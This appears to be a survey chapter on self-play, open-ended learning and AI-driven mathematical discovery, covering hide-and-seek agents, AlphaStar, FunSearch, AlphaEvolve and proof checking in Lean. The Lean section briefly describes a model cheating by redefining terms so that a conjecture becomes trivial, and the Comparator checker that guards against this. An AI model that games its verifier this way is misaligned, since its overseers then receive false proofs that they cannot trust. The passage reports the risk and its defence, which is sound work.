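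A fixed reward therefore led to behaviour that its designers had not foreseen. The behaviour was hardly superhuman, since a child would think of most of these strategies. The experiment is better evidence about how a curriculum can arise than about how far it can progress. Baker and colleagues think the game probably has no seventh stage, because its space of strategies is bounded. The progression also depended on their design choices. Fewer stages appeared when they varied the starting layouts less, and learning failed altogether when each training update used too little data.

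The hide-and-seek researchers also trained agents without the hide-and-seek reward, rewarding them instead for reaching situations they had rarely met before. This worked well when the researchers described a situation only by the positions of the boxes. When they used the full description, including speeds and rotations, the agents moved much less and hardly disturbed the boxes. The novelty reward produced interesting behaviour only after people had picked out the interesting features, whereas competition worked without that help. The comparison covers only two simple formulas for novelty, so it doesn't rule out better ones.

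Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster and scored higher than both comparison groups on three of five new tasks, such as placing boxes on marked sites, but the differences were small. The agents had learned a lot about hide-and-seek over six rounds of competition, but only a little of it helped with other tasks.

### When winning leads in circles

Self-play relies on the assumption that a program that beats its predecessor also beats its earlier ancestors. This holds if a single rating f measures everyone's strength, so that

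$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

Balduzzi and colleagues call such games transitive. Elo ratings rest on a similar assumption. If three players have ratings of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400, the strongest should beat the middle one about three-quarters of the time and the weakest about 91 per cent of the time.

Rock-paper-scissors works differently. The table gives the score of the move on the left against the move at the top.

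| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A program that starts by playing rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it by 1, but the fourth draws with the first because both play rock. No rating can describe this game, because the rating differences around any cycle must add up to zero, and here the winning margins add up to 3. Leibo and colleagues describe such an automatic curriculum as chasing its own tail.

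Cycles also occur in games with more room for skill. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide a budget among several areas, and whoever spends more in an area wins it. With 10 coins and three areas, (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 3, 3), which beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0). Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they say that few games are purely one or the other. Go is at least partly cyclic. KataGo easily beats human amateurs, the program trained to exploit KataGo nearly always beats it, and amateurs beat that program.

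Balduzzi and colleagues suggest training a varied population of programs instead of a single best one. They first find a mixture of the current programs that no single member can beat on average. If pᵢ is the share of program wᵢ in that mixture, the diversity of the population is

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max\big(\phi(w_i,w_j),\,0\big)$$

For rock, paper and scissors, each share is one third, and three of the nine pairings are wins by 1 point, so d is 3 × 1/9, or one third. For three copies of rock, d would be zero. The measure counts only differences that affect who wins, so new ways of losing do not increase it.

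To increase d, their algorithm trains each program in the mixture against the ones it already beats or ties with. Training programs against opponents that beat them would reduce the population's variety. Rock trained against paper, for example, would only become more like scissors. In Blotto and a related game, the method outperformed three alternatives for the same amount of training. Ordinary self-play did worst when the researchers judged it by its final version alone. When they kept all its versions, it slightly beat the other two alternatives in Blotto, which suggests that part of its weakness came from discarding old strategies. These are toy games, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work in a complicated one.

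### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is far more complicated. Players build an economy and an army in real time while seeing only part of what their opponent is doing, and armies counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned the game in a league of 12 continually training agents. The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

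| Type of agent | Number | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Themselves and past players |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The main agents, or past versions of them |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players |

A main agent played 35 per cent of its games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players. It spent the other 15 per cent on past exploiters and on old versions of main agents that it could no longer beat. If x_B is the agent's rate of winning against past player B, it met B with probability

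$$\frac{(1-x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^p}$$

where p controls how strongly the league favours difficult opponents. With p set to 2, an agent that wins 90, 50 and 10 per cent of its games against three past players would play them about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of the time. An opponent it always beats drops out of the schedule.

A main agent needs a strategy that works against everyone, so it may never explore one that works only against a particular weakness. Exploiters could specialise in such strategies, which forced the main agents to repair their faults. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes exploiters as training partners who expose a friend's flaws, and concludes that playing to win is not enough. This concedes a point to people who think a single objective narrows a search too much, but engineers decided that the league needed exploiters and chose which agents they should try to beat.

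In smaller tests, Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play produced highly rated agents that had forgotten how to beat some of their predecessors. The full league seems to have largely avoided this, because recent players mostly dominated older ones throughout training. The final agents were rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, which is an expert but not superhuman level, and one professional said he could still spot weaknesses. Another, Diego Schwimer, said that AlphaStar's unusual play made him question how much of the game professionals had explored. The ranking games were anonymous, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

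The league found these strategies with help from human data. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft, because using aircraft well takes thousands of correct actions. This makes winning a deceptive objective in Lehman and Stanley's sense. To get around this, the agents first learned from 971,000 recorded human games. Later they received extra rewards for following human build orders and a penalty whenever their choices strayed from what they had learned from people. According to DeepMind, the league would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without such prior knowledge.

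### Open-ended play under a fixed rule

Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo as both open-ended and superhuman in a narrow domain. They consider it open-ended because the successive versions of the program during training kept surprising experts, who could still learn from them. AlphaGo is therefore consistent with their claim that superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended. Because its goal was fixed, it is also evidence against the view that a system must choose its own goals to be open-ended.

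The paper's classification of AlphaGo as open-ended can hold only up to some time horizon, which is the weaker of its two notions of open-endedness. Go has a finite number of positions, so a program that reached perfect play would have no better strategy left to find.

Self-play in a single game cannot produce science that combines distant fields, because a program that plays only Go never encounters proteins or bridges. Letting it choose its own goals within Go would not remove this limit, which comes from its environment. The narrowness also makes self-play practical, because the rules of Go keep the search small, and Hughes and colleagues think people can learn from the results largely because people invented the game.

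*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a much larger environment, a simulated world in which DeepMind trained an agent called AdA. The world had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, such as discovering which objects combine to make another. Most tasks drawn at random were too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything. One automatic filter compared AdA's score on a task with that of an agent that did nothing. Another kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and replaced them as AdA improved. AdA learned to solve unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players.

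Even so, AdA's novelty levelled off after about a month, and Hughes and colleagues expect that with ten times as much computing it would almost certainly stop being open-ended. It still had untried tasks, since no agent could try all 10⁴⁰ of them. More training tasks and a larger agent both let AdA handle a wider range of environments, but Hughes and colleagues think it would need a richer world as well as a more capable agent to stay open-ended for longer. If a generator keeps combining the same few elements, an observer will eventually know what to expect, even if the combinations are endless.

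### Language models that set their own tasks

Self-play in games leaves a program little choice about its next task, but language models can have more. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a single model both to propose coding tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, its input and its output, and the model has to work out one of these from the other two. As *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the environment validates each proposed task and supplies a correct answer. The model then receives rewards for the quality of its tasks and the accuracy of its solutions.

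R-Zero trains two models from the same base, one to pose problems and one to solve them. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the Challenger learns to pose problems at the limit of what the Solver can do, and people supply no tasks. Agent0 extends the approach to tasks that require tools. *SPIRAL* (2025) returns to competitive games to train reasoning.

These systems come closer to self-direction than AlphaZero because a model chooses what to practise. But people wrote the rule that scores its choices, so the model still does not decide what is worth pursuing. The tasks are also exercises, and correctly predicting a program's output reveals nothing new if a computer can find that output by running the program. Any discovery would have to come later, when people apply the trained model to a problem whose answer they don't know.

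Progress in this kind of training can stall or reverse. *SPADE* (2026) says that R-Zero's improvement plateaued and that another system, PasoDoble, kept improving beyond that point. PasoDoble bases its questions on a store of knowledge from pretraining, so fresh material from outside the self-play loop may explain the difference.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) examines a worse failure, in which training breaks down permanently. It compares two safeguards, a filter on which proposed tasks enter training and a reward that depends on the true answer. Without the filter, training collapsed regardless of the reward. Letting the task-setter check its tasks against true answers made matters worse if the solver's reward did not depend on those answers. Training also collapsed in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations, where every expression has one unambiguous result, so the quirks of real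 programming languages did not cause the collapse. A correct evaluator is therefore not enough to prevent collapse if the system can fill its training with bad tasks.

Models also seem to need help to vary their tasks. *Tool-R0* (2026), which describes a system for learning to use software tools, reports that its model kept returning to a small set of likely patterns when it was told only to produce diverse tasks. The researchers therefore drew the subject, the type of context, and the number of tools and steps from a user-defined distribution, so people specified the variety as well as the check.

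"Zero data" usually means that people supply no tasks, but the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead start with two untrained models. A generator writes programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any possible program, and a learner predicts their output one byte at a time. Neither model trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of several natural datasets improved steadily as self-play used more computing power.

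Cowsik and colleagues fixed the machine and the task of predicting its output, but let the generator search among all the programs the machine can run. Their result weakens the idea that what a system learns from its own tasks must stay within a domain people chose. However, it is a proof of concept, and predicting existing data better is not the same as discovering something.

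## What program search found in mathematics and algorithm design

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work from the start on problems whose answers nobody knows, unlike models that set their own exercises. A few of their results contain a new idea that people can state and use elsewhere. More often, the result is an object or procedure that beats the best one known, whether or not anybody understands why it works. Some results only improve a number, such as a bound that mathematicians have been tightening for decades.

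New ideas matter most to the debate over self-directed novelty, since Cao and Yang's objection concerns new concepts and not better scores.

### AlphaTensor's multiplication game

In 2022, before either system existed, DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to matrix multiplication and called the result AlphaTensor. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of individual entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, though it needs more additions. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, one can cut each into four 2×2 blocks, use Strassen's method to reduce the problem to 7 multiplications of blocks, and use it again for each of those. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications of entries instead of 64.

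AlphaTensor treated the search for a scheme with fewer multiplications as a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the player tries to reach an array of zeros in as few moves as possible. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) reports that AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices from 49 to 47, but only in "characteristic 2", a form of arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The result is a better scheme for this narrow setting, but it doesn't show how to find a shorter one.

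### Building a cap set

AlphaTensor searched directly for the list of multiplications, whereas FunSearch searches for a short program that builds the desired object. FunSearch used this approach on the cap set problem.

In two dimensions there are nine points, each written as two digits from 0, 1 and 2. Three different points lie on a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For example, 00, 11 and 22 form a line. So do 01, 12 and 20, although this line wraps around from one edge of the grid to the opposite one. The table shows a cap set of four points, with the first digit on the left and the second along the top.

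| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | In the set | In the set | Completes a line with 00 and 01 |
| **1** | In the set | In the set | Completes a line with 10 and 11 |
| **2** | Completes a line with 00 and 10 | Completes a line with 01 and 11 | Completes a line with 00 and 11 |

Each of the other five points would complete a line, so the set cannot grow. The problem quickly becomes intractable in higher dimensions. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote, mathematicians knew the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. The researchers estimated that a brute-force search in eight dimensions would involve about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities.

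FunSearch's priority function runs inside a fixed program called the skeleton. The skeleton sorts the points from highest to lowest priority, then adds each in turn unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set.

The starting priority function returned 0 for every point, so the order depended only on how the program listed them. If it lists them in ordinary counting order, the skeleton collects exactly the 2ⁿ points in n dimensions that contain no zeros. The table compares this starting result with the records.

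| Dimensions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priorities | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Best known before FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

The skeleton can produce any cap set. If a function gives priority 1 to the members of a cap set and 0 to all other points, the greedy program will collect every member, because no three of them form a line. However, the language model has to write the function in a few lines of code. This favours sets with a regular pattern, since a short program can't describe an arbitrary list of 512 points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this preference for short descriptions is the main reason FunSearch can handle such large problems.

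In one round of the search, FunSearch might draw two functions from its database that build sets of 400 and 420 points. It names the weaker one "priority_v0" and the stronger one "priority_v1", and ends the prompt with the empty header of "priority_v2". The language model then writes the next function in what looks like a series of improvements. Showing the model two earlier functions worked better than showing it one, but showing it more than two helped little. FunSearch draws both functions from the same island, so a weaker approach can develop for a while without competing against the current leader.

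The language model was Codey, a general coding model, and the researchers don't think it used much information about cap sets. They think it supplied a variety of working programs, some with an interesting idea, and that the evaluator picked out the small improvements.

The function behind the 512-point set compares matching positions and also treats points without zeros as a special case. The researchers used it to work out a construction with four groups of 128 points. One group contains half of the 256 points that have no zeros, those in which at least two of three particular pairs of positions match. The points in the other groups have three or four zeros in prescribed places.

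The previous record of 496 came from a complicated method of combining smaller cap sets. Nobody gave FunSearch that method, but the larger set it found shares some striking properties with the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions. Mathematicians can partly explain the new construction, which seems to use a kind of structure they had seen before.

### From one cap set to every dimension

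Mathematicians care less about the record in one dimension than about the growth rate γ, also called the capacity. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, its exact definition is

$$\gamma = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$$

Any cap set gives a lower bound on γ. The 512-point set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. The Hill cap has only 112 points but gives 112^(1/6), or about 2.196, so the new record did not improve the general bound.

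Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are collections of strings that specify how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. FunSearch built the admissible sets with the same greedy method, using a new priority function.

| Lower bound on γ | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 2.2101 | Earlier work, 1994 |
| 2.2173 | Earlier work, 2004 |
| 2.2180 | Earlier work, 2022 |
| 2.2184 | FunSearch: 792 strings of length 12 |
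| 2.2194 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only: 3,003 strings of length 15 |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only: 237,984 strings of length 24 |

The researchers noticed the symmetry in the first of these results. The program handled the 12 positions as four groups of three, and rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. Restricting the search to symmetric sets let the researchers work with longer strings, and about four-fifths of the total gain came after they did this.

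The symmetry is the closest FunSearch's work on cap sets came to a new idea. The search had selected the program only for its score, but people recognised the symmetry in it and saw how to use it. The three improvements to the lower bound together closed only about 0.4 per cent of the gap to the upper bound of 2.756.

### A rule for packing bins

FunSearch's other main result is a practical procedure for online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program has to place each in a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. Two simple rules are common. First fit puts an item in the first bin with enough room. Best fit chooses the bin with the least room that can still hold it.

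FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that scores the bins. The table shows how many bins each rule used beyond a theoretical minimum.

| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, smallest problems | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Standard benchmark, largest problems | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Simulated workload, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
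| Simulated workload, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For the standard benchmark, the search used only generated problems of the smallest size, yet FunSearch's advantage grew on larger ones. Its result therefore did more than exploit features of the training examples.

The published code for one of the rules is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose an item of size 28 arrives when two open bins have 40 and 60 units of room. Best fit puts it in the bin with 40 and leaves a gap of 12, which may be too small for anything that arrives later. FunSearch's rule puts it in the bin with 60 and leaves a more useful space of 32. If the fuller bin had only 30 units left, FunSearch's rule would use that bin, because the item would almost fill it.

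This counts as a small new idea, since an engineer could apply the principle without running FunSearch. But the researchers compared it only with first fit and best fit. It improved on these commonly used rules, but the results don't show how it compares with the best methods specialists could devise for the same data.

### How AlphaEvolve differs

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's loop of writing, scoring and selecting programs but removes many of its restrictions. The table is based on a comparison by AlphaEvolve's developers, reprinted in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

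| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a more capable language model | None | Better results |
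| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, with more background and feedback |
| Measures it can optimise | One | Several at once |

Users also describe the problem in ordinary language, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* explains that AlphaEvolve adds this description to its prompts. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve's database can keep programs that differ in features such as length and complexity, as well as the highest-scoring ones.

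In mathematics, people use AlphaEvolve in two ways. The first, search mode, evolves programs that search for good arrangements, because asking a language model for a program takes far longer than checking a small geometric arrangement. Each program receives the best arrangement found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is that of the best arrangement it finds.

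Early in a run, the best programs tend to search widely, while later ones make fine adjustments to an already good arrangement. The final answer can therefore come from a chain of specialised programs. The answer is easy to check, but how the programs reached it may be very hard to interpret.

The other way, called generaliser mode, is to search for one program that solves a problem at every size. AlphaEvolve scores programs on a range of sizes, and the aim is for it to find a pattern in its solutions to small cases and turn that pattern into a general formula. This is harder than search mode, but when it works, mathematicians get a claim about infinitely many cases that they can try to prove, rather than the single object or number that search mode usually gives.

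### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. The setting is important because people had long known how to do this with 48 if the entries are ordinary numbers. Shmuel Winograd published a suitable identity in 1968:

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

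Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four terms, so it needs two products like the first one on the right, which makes 32 in all. The correction x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so one can calculate 8 of each and reuse them, for a total of 48 multiplications.

The identity works only if y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is true of numbers but usually false of matrices. Winograd's method therefore fails if the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's scheme doesn't need this condition, so a program can apply it to blocks, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds would take about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

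Novikov and colleagues presented the scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. That claim is doubtful, because Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024, found by numerical optimisation. The two schemes do seem to be different, though. Dumas and colleagues cite independent work which concludes that no change of coordinates turns one into the other.

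Dumas and colleagues then removed the need for complex numbers. Their method starts from the fact that, for invertible matrices U, V and W,

$$(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW) = U^{-1}(AB)W$$

One can therefore change the coordinates of A and B, multiply them, and change the answer back. Doing this to an existing scheme gives another with the same number of multiplications and possibly simpler coefficients, but there are infinitely many changes to try.

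To narrow the choice, the mathematicians studied the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's scheme and found that two of its products generate all the others, one producing a family of 16 and the other a family of 32. They then only needed a change of coordinates that removed the complex numbers from those two products and from the symmetries. The resulting scheme uses only fractions and works in any number system except those of characteristic 2, where AlphaTensor's scheme with 47 multiplications already applies. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which had reduced the number of multiplications from 66 to 63.

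AlphaEvolve contributed a better construction. The search had no instruction to look for symmetry, and people had to uncover it to make the scheme more general. The new version is not yet practical because it also needs 315 additions and simple scalings for every 48 multiplications. Dumas and colleagues see it as a first step towards a practical algorithm, but its memory use and number of additions still need work.

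### Google's data centres and chips

AlphaEvolve's gains in Google's own computing are easier to value, but all the figures come from the company. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved scheduling, sped up the training of Gemini, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming generation of Google's TPU chips. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, also reports improvements to compiler-generated code.

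These results are better procedures for well-understood tasks. For example, scheduling jobs on a cluster is closely related to bin packing, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues had suggested using FunSearch's rules for it. A saving of less than 1 per cent can be worth a lot to a company as large as Google, but it doesn't show that the search found a new principle.

### Sixty-seven problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, some already solved. The researchers set out to report every attempt, including the failures. This answers Davis's complaint about FunSearch, that nobody outside the project knew how many problems its researchers had tried. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several.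 Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

One of the improvements concerns functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Combining f with itself gives a new function,

$$(f*f)(t) = \int f(x)\,f(t-x)\,dx$$

The problem is to find the largest constant C such that the peak of f∗f is always at least C times the square of the area under f. The constant matters in additive combinatorics, where it helps determine how large certain sets of whole numbers can be. Any particular f gives an upper bound:

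$$C \le \frac{\max_t\,(f*f)(t)}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}$$

If f has a constant height of 1, the area is 1/2 and the peak of f∗f is also 1/2, so C is at most 2. The curve 1/√(2x + 1/2) lowers this bound to π/2, about 1.5708, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible. They later divided the interval into short pieces, gave f a constant height on each, and used a computer to adjust the heights. Ten pieces are enough to get below π/2, and by the time of the study the best bound was 1.50992.

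In search mode, AlphaEvolve reduced the upper bound on C to 1.5032, after the researchers gave it an existing method for adjusting the heights. Since C is known to be at least 1.28, this narrowed the gap between the bounds by about 3 per cent. Damek Davis then tried a range of other optimisation methods but could not improve the result.

The cheapest way to beat the old bound was to run a small language model many times, which cost only a few dollars in total. A more expensive model needed about half as many calls, but its price for the same amount of text was 15 to 30 times higher. The function behind the new bound is highly irregular, and its shape gives little hint of the true value of C.

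AlphaEvolve came closer to a theorem with Kakeya sets. Here the coordinates of each point run from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number, and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how few points it can have. In generaliser mode, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that gives an upper bound of

$$\frac{p^3}{4} + \frac{7p^2}{8} - \frac{1}{8}$$

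for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, this is 697 of the 2,197 points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

This part of the work used almost no human reasoning and covered infinitely many cases. But mathematicians already knew the first two terms of the formula, so the improvement affects only the much smaller remainder.

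In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction very similar to a published one that the researchers had not given it. Deep Think's proof revealed a connection to elliptic curves, a central subject in number theory. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The Kakeya results are better constructions built from familiar ideas, though people might have needed a lot of trial and error to find them.

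A related problem, on Nikodym sets, did lead to a new approach. A set is Nikodym if every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising construction from complicated surfaces, but it was hard to analyse with Deep Think. Starting from this construction, the mathematicians had the idea of using simpler surfaces and adding some random choices, which gave a better bound than any previously known. Tao wrote a separate paper on the result.

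AlphaEvolve failed on the two-dimensional version of the same problem. If each coordinate can take q values, where q is the square of a prime, an already known set leaves out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only around q log q, far fewer when q is large. Georgiev and colleagues report that it also fell well short of the best answer on several other problems, and that it sometimes did poorly when the score did not improve smoothly.

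Like FunSearch with cap sets, AlphaEvolve finds examples but does not rule out better ones. In many of the 67 problems, it could therefore work on only one of the two bounds.

The restriction has exceptions, because some proofs of impossibility depend on a cleverly chosen object. A later version of *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* cites work that used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to certain problems. One of these problems is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places.

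Georgiev and colleagues accept that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with established methods. Other researchers had already improved on some of the bounds that Google announced when it introduced AlphaEvolve. The four mathematicians were more impressed by how many problems they could study without an expert supervising each one. They concede that AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new insight.

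### The matrix multiplication exponent

A scheme for 4×4 matrices saves work at practical sizes, but theorists also want to know how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large. They describe this growth with the exponent ω, defined so that the best possible algorithm multiplies two n×n matrices in roughly n^ω operations. The usual method has an exponent of 3, Strassen's about 2.81, and repeated use of the 48-multiplication scheme about 2.79. By 1990, mathematicians had used far more indirect methods to prove that ω is below 2.376, and improvements since then have been tiny.

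Recent record upper bounds on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, depend on a large optimisation problem. Mathematicians have proved that any parameters satisfying the problem's constraints give an upper bound on ω, and better parameters give a smaller one. The problem suits AlphaEvolve because a computer can score every attempt.

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reduced the bound in two stages.

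| Stage | Upper bound on ω | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 2.371339 | |
| Researchers' redesigned optimisation | About 2.371242 | About 0.000097 |
| AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimisation program | 2.371177 | About 0.000065 |

In the first stage, the researchers reformulated the problem so they could solve a larger version, with nearly 7 million parameters instead of about 25,000. They then adjusted the parameters by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. This produced about 60 per cent of the total gain before they used AlphaEvolve.

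In the second stage, AlphaEvolve rewrote parts of the optimisation program. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, starting from the best parameters its parent program had found. The researchers checked the final bound with exact fractions, so rounding errors could not have produced the improvement.

The result is a lower exponent, and the researchers devised the main change in method themselves. For matrices with a million rows, this reduction would cut the number of operations by about 0.2 per cent, ignoring constant factors. Dupont and colleagues point out that most improvements in the past 40 years have been of similar size. They think the same approach could yield further small gains, but that a larger reduction will probably need new mathematical ideas.

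## Open problems solved by general reasoning models

Most open problems in mathematics have no quantity like ω that a program can reduce a little at a time. They require a proof of a general statement, and a proof with one gap fails. Since May 2026, however, AI companies have announced that language models built for general reasoning have solved many such problems.

Earlier tests of AI on open problems avoided this difficulty by using problems whose answer is an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy to check (Adamczewski and Bloom 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Human referees can also judge proofs, but slowly. In the First Proof project, thirty experts reviewed only 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each.

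### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, defines standard objects such as prime numbers and graphs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a division of labour in which AI explores and conjectures while Lean verifies.

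Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it rejects a proof that fails at the last step just as it rejects nonsense. A model can still make progress by proving smaller statements, called lemmas, and using Lean to check each one. But Lean can't determine whether a lemma will help with the main problem.

A model might also cheat, for example by changing the definition of a prime number so that a conjecture about primes becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, to match a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

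None of this establishes that the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy or false one. Ordinary mathematical language can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of problems posed by Paul Erdős and resolved nine. These came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers it contains, which mathematicians can define in several ways. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

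### Training against Lean

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. The position is what remains to be proved, each move is a proof step, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

AlphaProof has no opponent to provide new challenges, so it needs a large supply of problems. A language model produced them by translating ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, one contributor compared this kind of training to how AlphaZero learned Go. A mistranslation does little harm in training, because the network can still practise on the altered problem. It would matter a great deal in a real problem, and people translated the 2024 Olympiad questions for AlphaProof by hand.

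A network rewarded only for complete proofs learns nothing from a problem it never solves. During the Olympiad, AlphaProof therefore made its own intermediate tasks by generating variations of the contest problems people had set, and it trained on those until it could prove the originals.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that in July 2025 an experimental general reasoning model from OpenAI solved five of six Olympiad problems in ordinary prose, without Lean. Three former medallists graded its answers. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently pointed out that nobody could hire enough people to grade such long proofs for training. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model, but the result suggests that a system can learn to write proofs without a proof assistant checking every step.

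### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Erdős, a leading twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems that varied widely in difficulty. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI released in September 2026, Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on a website he runs. He chose only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

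Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could use an offline library of 476,000 papers. It had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at about 10,000 dollars per solution.

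They also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets. These brought the total to five conjectures. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The table includes the official run.

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
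| 74 | Can graphs that are as close as one likes to two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | No | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126 | Does the number of primes dividing the sums of pairs from n numbers always grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| 571 | Can every fractional exponent from 1 up to 2 describe how many edges a graph can have while avoiding some fixed two-colourable graph? | Yes | 1 of 3 | 617 |

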